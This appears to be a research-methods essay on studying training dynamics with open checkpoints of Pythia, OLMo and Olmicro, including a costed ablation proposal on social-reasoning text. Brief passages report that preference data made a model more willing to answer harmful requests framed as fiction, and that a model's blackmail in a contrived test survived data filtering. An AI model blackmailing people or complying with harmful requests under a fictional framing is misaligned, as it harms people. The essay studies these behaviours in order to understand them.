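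In the Pythia models, the probability of the correct ending had started to rise by about 100 million tokens, rose steeply until between one and ten billion, and then levelled off. The correct ending was then about 30 to 35 times as probable as the incorrect one, and Olmo 3 reached a similar ratio. The models' vectors for the same words settled much later, after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and two trillion in Olmo 3. The study concludes that models master word forms before word meanings become stable.

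The second half of that conclusion is less secure than the first. To judge whether a vector had settled, the researchers compared it with the same vector at the final checkpoint. That similarity must reach 1 at the end of a run of any length. Both plateaus also begin about a third of the way through pretraining, at 100 billion of Pythia's 300 billion tokens and two trillion of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion. The measure may therefore reflect the progress of the run more than the amount of text a model needs to learn what words mean. Olmicro could help test this, because its pretraining runs range from 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens. If the vectors settle a third of the way through at every model size, the length of the run is the more likely explanation.

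Most learning happens early, so evenly spaced checkpoints are a poor choice for this kind of study. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares language models with recordings of human brain activity. It uses ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B between one billion and four trillion tokens, each about 2.5 times as far into training as the one before. With even spacing, the second checkpoint would have been at about 445 billion tokens, long after the model had learned basic grammar. The researchers then repeated the experiment on two Pythia models to check that the result was not specific to OLMo 2.

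*What do Language Models Learn and When?* covers nine models but leaves out the Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly. Olmicro 275M may be good enough to extend such studies to smaller sizes.

Observation can also test whether one model predicts another. In a 2023 follow-up to Pythia, Stella Biderman and other researchers gave the models 32 tokens from a training passage and checked whether they continued with exactly the next 32. They wanted to know whether smaller models could predict what the 12-billion-parameter model would memorize. The large model had memorized nearly everything the small ones had, but the smallest models missed most of what it had memorized. So if a small model recites a private document from the training data, a developer can expect that the large model probably will too, but a small model's failure to recite the document doesn't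 show that it's safe.

### Branching: what a change does

In Pythia's pronoun experiment, an early branching study, the researchers went back to a late checkpoint, changed the remaining training text and trained again from there. *Math Models*, a collection on Hugging Face, applies the idea to post-training. It starts from 15 checkpoints of one pretraining run, the first at 10.5 billion tokens. For each checkpoint, it includes a version with the learning rate lowered, a version with supervised fine-tuning on top of that, and copies from every 100 steps of reinforcement learning, up to step 3,000. The collection has 33 models per starting checkpoint and 495 in all, but it doesn't include their optimizer states.

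Every branch follows the same steps, so researchers can see how the amount of pretraining changes what post-training adds. Shen and colleagues used a similar design in their mathematics experiment with OLMo 2 checkpoints.

### Tracing: which text is behind a behaviour

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes a study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty. They wanted to know which training text gives Olmo 3 its social reasoning, the ability to interpret people's beliefs, feelings and intentions.

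Their method, influence functions, estimates how a single training document affects the answer to a particular question. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on document $z$, and $g_q$ the gradient of the loss on the correct answer to question $q$. One small training step on the document, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on the answer by about

$$-\eta\, g_q^\top g_z$$

In a model with two parameters, where $\eta = 0.01$ and $g_q = (2, 1)$, a document with the gradient (1, 0) lowers the loss on the answer by 0.02, and a document with the gradient (−1, 1) raises it by 0.01. Influence functions refine this estimate by replacing $g_q^\top g_z$ with $g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$, where the matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves. For a model with billions of parameters, $H$ is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers use approximations.

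Matlin and Chakraborty sampled 5.68 million of the about 1.26 billion documents in Dolma 3, Olmo 3's training collection, across 576 categories of topic and format. They estimated each category's influence on four benchmarks: SocialIQA for social reasoning, ARC-Challenge for scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU for knowledge. Olmo 3's answers to SocialIQA drew unusually heavily on literature, customer support and question-and-answer threads, and writing about social life, while its answers to the other three drew more on technical and scientific writing.

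They then had Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This comparison was well chosen because it rules out the possibility that unlearning any literature would have done the same damage. But unlearning changes a finished model to make certain text less likely, and the result may not match a model that never saw the text. The direct test is to retrain without it. By the earlier estimates, repeating mid-training once would cost about $4,700 for Olmo 3 7B and $140 for Olmicro 275M.

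Tracing can also start from behaviour nobody was looking for. According to Ai2, the interpretability company Goodfire examined the preference data for Olmo 3, which pairs better and worse responses to the same prompt. Training on these pairs improved the model overall but also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this increased willingness to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it, then tested targeted changes to the data.

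The same method revealed a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which no ordinary safety test would have included. But Goodfire's approach requires public post-training data, so for now tracing in Olmicro must focus on pretraining and mid-training.

### A proposed experiment: removing interpersonal text from mid-training

This proposed experiment builds on the Georgia Tech result. It tests whether a model gets worse at social reasoning if its mid-training contains no interpersonal text, meaning web pages in the four kinds of writing that stood out for SocialIQA. The hypothesis is that removing this text lowers the SocialIQA score more than removing the same amount of other text. The smallest difference worth detecting is one percentage point.

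#### Choosing the text, the size and the checkpoint

Researchers can first count the interpersonal text in the mid-training mix by labeling its web pages with WebOrganizer, the tool behind the 576 categories. The calculations here use an assumed share of 5% of the mix, or five billion tokens.

Labelling software makes mistakes, so someone also has to read a sample of what remains. If 200 random documents contain no interpersonal text, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5%. In a mix of 95 billion tokens, that would be 1.4 billion, more than a quarter of the amount removed. A sample of 1,000 documents with no such text would lower the limit to about 0.3 billion tokens.

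The 275M model is the best place to start. It is cheap to train and gets a larger share of its text from mid-training than the other models do. But it must already be reasonably good at the task, or its score will have no room to fall. SocialIQA has three options per question, so guessing gives 33%. If Ai2's own mid-trained 275M checkpoint scores below about 43%, the 450M model would be safer, at $250 per run.

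Every run should start from the last pretraining checkpoint, as Ai2's did. The altered runs then differ from Ai2's recipe only in the text.

#### The control runs

Simply deleting five billion tokens would also shorten the training, so other text has to take their place. A comparison with Ai2's original mix would then mix up two changes, the loss of the interpersonal text and the arrival of the replacement. The proposal therefore uses three mixes:

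| Mid-training mix | Runs | Node-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2's original mix | 4 | 16 | $560 |
| Interpersonal text replaced | 10 | 39 | $1,400 |
| Random other web text replaced | 10 | 39 | $1,400 |

The last two mixes receive the same new text, which consists of web pages from other categories that are not already in the mix. The random text should come from web pages of similar length and quality. If it included worked math solutions, for instance, the two mixes would differ in much more than their social content.

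If the setup is correct, the four runs on the original mix should come close to Ai2's own mid-trained checkpoint, especially in loss on text outside the training set, which usually varies less between runs than test scores do. Amirkhanyan and colleagues passed a similar check when they reproduced both the pretraining and mid-training of Olmo 3 7B.

#### The number of runs

All the runs start with identical parameters, so the seed changes only the order of the text. That can still shift a score by a noticeable amount. Suppose the scores of runs on the same mix have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. With ten runs per mix, the standard error of the difference between two mixes is

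$$0.7\sqrt{\frac{2}{10}} \approx 0.31 \text{ points}$$

The experiment would then detect a true difference of one point about 85% of the time. The four runs on the original mix give an early estimate of the standard deviation, but with so few runs it could easily be off by 40%, so it makes sense to recalculate once the first altered runs are finished.

#### The measure

The main measure is accuracy on SocialIQA, chosen before the first run. Testing 20 independent benchmarks at the usual 5% significance threshold and reporting whichever one moved would produce at least one false positive 64% of the time.

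A second measure is useful for understanding the result. If $\ell_1$ is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, and $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ are those of the wrong ones, then

$$\frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2} + e^{\ell_3}}$$

is the share of probability on the correct answer. It can fall from 0.60 to 0.45 without changing the model's choice, so it may show an effect that accuracy misses.

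The same runs should also be evaluated on ARC-Challenge and the science part of MMLU. Matlin and Chakraborty found that interpersonal writing influenced both reasoning benchmarks more than the knowledge benchmarks. If that holds here, SocialIQA scores should fall most and MMLU scores least.

#### What would count against the hypothesis

With these numbers, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.66 points on either side of the measured difference.

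- If the model without interpersonal text scores 1.3 points lower than the comparison model, the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.0. This supports the hypothesis.
- If it scores 0.2 points lower, the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9. This excludes a difference of one point and counts against the hypothesis.
- If it scores 0.6 points lower, the interval includes both zero and one. The experiment needs more runs.

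An equal drop on all three benchmarks would also count against it, because the altered mix would then be worse in general, not specifically for social reasoning.

Even a clear negative result would be weak evidence about whether interpersonal text matters at all. If such text also makes up 5% of pretraining, the 275M model has already trained on 21 billion tokens of it, and the experiment only reduces the total from 26 billion to 21 billion. Other text may also teach the same thing. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried to remove unwanted traits from a model by filtering its fine-tuning data. For two traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the responses with another model's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts altogether did not. Fine-tuning on another model's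 responses differs from mid-training on web pages, but the finding shows that a behaviour can survive the removal of its apparent source.

For another $1,400, ten more runs with twice the usual amount of interpersonal text would show whether adding more of it helps. For someone designing a training mix, that may be more useful to know than whether the model can do without it.

#### A second stage at 1.4 billion parameters

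Five runs of each altered mix on the 1.4B model would take about 240 node-hours and cost $8,700, bringing the whole experiment to 335 node-hours and roughly $12,000. These figures assume that the chips reach half their peak speed. Ai2's announcement implies 35% for its smallest model, and at that rate the first stage would take about 135 node-hours instead of 94.

With five runs per mix, the standard error at 1.4B would be 0.44 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of 1.5 points but not one of half a point.

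The larger model should start from the pretraining checkpoint closest to 423 billion tokens, which would give it roughly the same exposure to interpersonal text as the 275M model. By its last pretraining checkpoint, it has read about 130 billion tokens of such text under the same assumption, so removing five billion more would hardly change the total. Using the earlier checkpoint requires no other change to the recipe because Ai2 kept the training stages separate.

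### How checkpoint studies go wrong

#### The earliest learning falls between two checkpoints

Olmicro's checkpoints are about 6.4 billion tokens apart on average. In Pythia, the grammatical endings were already becoming more likely by 100 million tokens and had levelled off by ten billion at the latest. On a plot of Olmicro's regular checkpoints, such an ability would be absent at the start and nearly complete at the next point. If the first trained checkpoint scores close to the final one, that is a sign that the checkpoints missed most of the learning. The language acquisition study had this problem with Olmo 3, which has no released checkpoints near the first turning point.

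Ai2 reran OLMo 2 1B's early training and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000, or about 78 billion tokens. The original release has only four of these, at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so the new set fills some large gaps. It still misses the very beginning of training, because the first checkpoint after step 0 comes at 2.1 billion tokens, more than 20 times as far into training as the first change in Pythia.

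Anyone studying that stage in Olmicro would have to rerun it and save the model after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, as EleutherAI did when training Pythia. At Olmicro's average batch size, 100 million tokens take only 16 steps.

#### A difference between two runs is only luck

Olmicro has one run per size, and a single run can behave oddly in ways that another run would not. For example, in the language acquisition study, Pythia 6.9B failed to prefer "happiness" to "happy" after "Smiles indicate", although the 410M, 1B and 12B models got it right. The researchers suggest this is U-shaped learning, in which an ability appears, disappears as a model trains on more varied text, and then returns.

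Chance explains it just as well. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of failing any given item because of its particular starting point and text order. The probability that only the 6.9B model of these four fails is

$$0.95^3 \times 0.05 \approx 4.3\%$$

Across 32 items, this exact pattern would turn up 1.4 times on average. The study's GPT-2 results make this more plausible. Of five models with the same design and data but different seeds, three failed one of the verb tests and two passed.

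A result is suspect if it appears at only one model size and on one item, with no trend across neighboring sizes. Repeating a branching experiment with several seeds is practical, as the proposal above shows, but all the repeats share the same pretraining run. Strictly, they would show only how that model responds to a change in mid-training. A claim about 275-million-parameter models in general would require new pretraining runs.

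#### A checkpoint saved at a high learning rate looks worse than it is

If scores on many unrelated tests jump together near the end of pretraining, at the same fraction of the run for every model size, the falling learning rate is the most likely cause. A skill that depended only on the amount of text would instead appear after a similar number of tokens at every size.

*Math Models* deals with this by first lowering the learning rate from each checkpoint. For Olmicro 275M, a run of ten billion tokens would take about 24 minutes on one node and cost $14, or about $210 for 15 checkpoints. All the runs should use the same text, preferably the pretraining mix, because the models would also learn new material from curated text, and the comparison would no longer isolate what each checkpoint had already learned.

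#### Size and data grow together

This can mislead researchers in a branching study as easily as in a comparison of scores. In the proposed experiment, the 275M model reads 19% of its interpersonal text during mid-training, while the 2.7B model reads only 2% of its interpersonal text then. If both started from their last pretraining checkpoints, removing that text from mid-training would very likely affect the larger model less. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that large models depend less on interpersonal text.

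One more branch, with mid-training started from the 2.7B model's checkpoint at 423 billion tokens, would separate the two explanations. If the effect returns, the amount of earlier text was responsible. If it stays small, model size is the better explanation.

#### Attention tools miss most of the layers

Only six of Olmicro 2.7B's 30 layers have attention weights to display, so a researcher who finds no attention head that copies names from earlier in the text might conclude that the model can't copy names, when a recurrent layer is copying them.

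It is possible to calculate something similar for a Gated DeltaNet layer. If the update from the section on the network's design is written out for all the tokens so far, the output for token $t$ is a sum of the earlier values $v_i$, each multiplied by

$$w_{t,i} = \beta_i\, k_i^\top M_{i+1} M_{i+2} \cdots M_t\, q_t, \qquad M_j = \alpha_j\,(I - \beta_j k_j k_j^\top)$$

The product of matrices contains all the fading and erasing that has happened since token $i$.

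The two-dimensional example from that section shows how these weights differ from attention. After all four values are in the state, the query (1, 0) gives these weights:

| Stored value | Key | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 3) | (0, 1) | −0.48 |
| (4, 4) | (1, 0) | 0.64 |
| (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 |

The weighted sum of the values is (3.16, 1.72), the same answer as before. The first value has a weight of zero because the third replaced it. One weight is negative and the weights add up to 0.76, whereas attention weights are always positive and add up to one. A program that colours tokens by attention weight would need changes to display these weights sensibly, and a researcher would have to decide what a negative weight means.

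Methods that don't depend on a layer's internals work on both attention and recurrent layers. In activation patching, for example, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy one layer's output from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes. Checking an attention map this way is a good precaution, because if patching the recurrent layers changes the answer and patching the attention layers doesn't, the map was showing the wrong place.

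### Do findings in small models hold in large ones?

The best evidence that small experiments often predict the results of larger ones comes from DataDecide, a set of models Ai2 built to test this for training data. Ai2 trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text, using three random seeds. The researchers ranked the collections by how well small models performed after training on them, then checked the ranking against models with one billion parameters. When the small models had 150 million parameters, the ranking matched the larger models' results for about 80% of pairs of collections.

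That is much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and it takes a small fraction of the compute. But 25 collections make 300 pairs, so the small models got about 60 of them wrong, and the largest models were only about seven times the size of the small ones. DataDecide also found that on several benchmarks, the probabilities a small model assigns to correct answers are a better guide than its accuracy, which is another reason to record both in the proposed experiment.

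Olmicro's own scaling fit and some of the evidence on how models learn also suggest that results from small models can carry over to larger ones. The fit closely predicted the 2.7B model's average score. In the language acquisition study, Pythia 70M and Pythia 12B went through the same three phases and started to learn word forms at about the same point, even though the larger model is 170 times the size of the smaller one.

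Other findings depend heavily on size. Someone who studied only the Pythia models below 2.8 billion parameters would have concluded that a fact's frequency in the training data hardly affects recall. In the memorization study, small models did not memorize most of what the largest one did. The order in which abilities appear may therefore carry over to larger models better than a finding that a model lacks some ability or is unaffected by some change.

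Repeating an experiment on all five Olmicro sizes shows whether an effect grows or shrinks with size, but not how large it would be in bigger models. Suppose removing a kind of text lowers a score by 2 points at 275M and by 1 point at 2.7B. If the effect falls by one point with every tenfold increase in size, it disappears at about 27 billion parameters. If it halves instead, it is still half a point at that size and never reaches zero. At 810M, the effect would be 1.53 points in the first case and 1.45 in the second. That difference is too small to detect with ten runs per mix and the standard error of 0.31 assumed above.

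A few runs on a larger model would be more informative than many more on the small ones. Olmo 3 7B is a natural choice because its data and checkpoints are also public. Five mid-training runs on each of two data mixes would cost about $47,000 at 100 billion tokens per run, or $4,700 with Ai2's ten-billion-token sample of the mid-training data. The cheaper version would need to be compared with small-model runs of the same length, since a tenth of the training may produce a smaller effect. Olmo 3 also has a different mix of layers from Olmicro. Agreement between Olmo 3 and Olmicro would therefore be stronger evidence than agreement within Olmicro, but a disagreement could come from either size or architecture.
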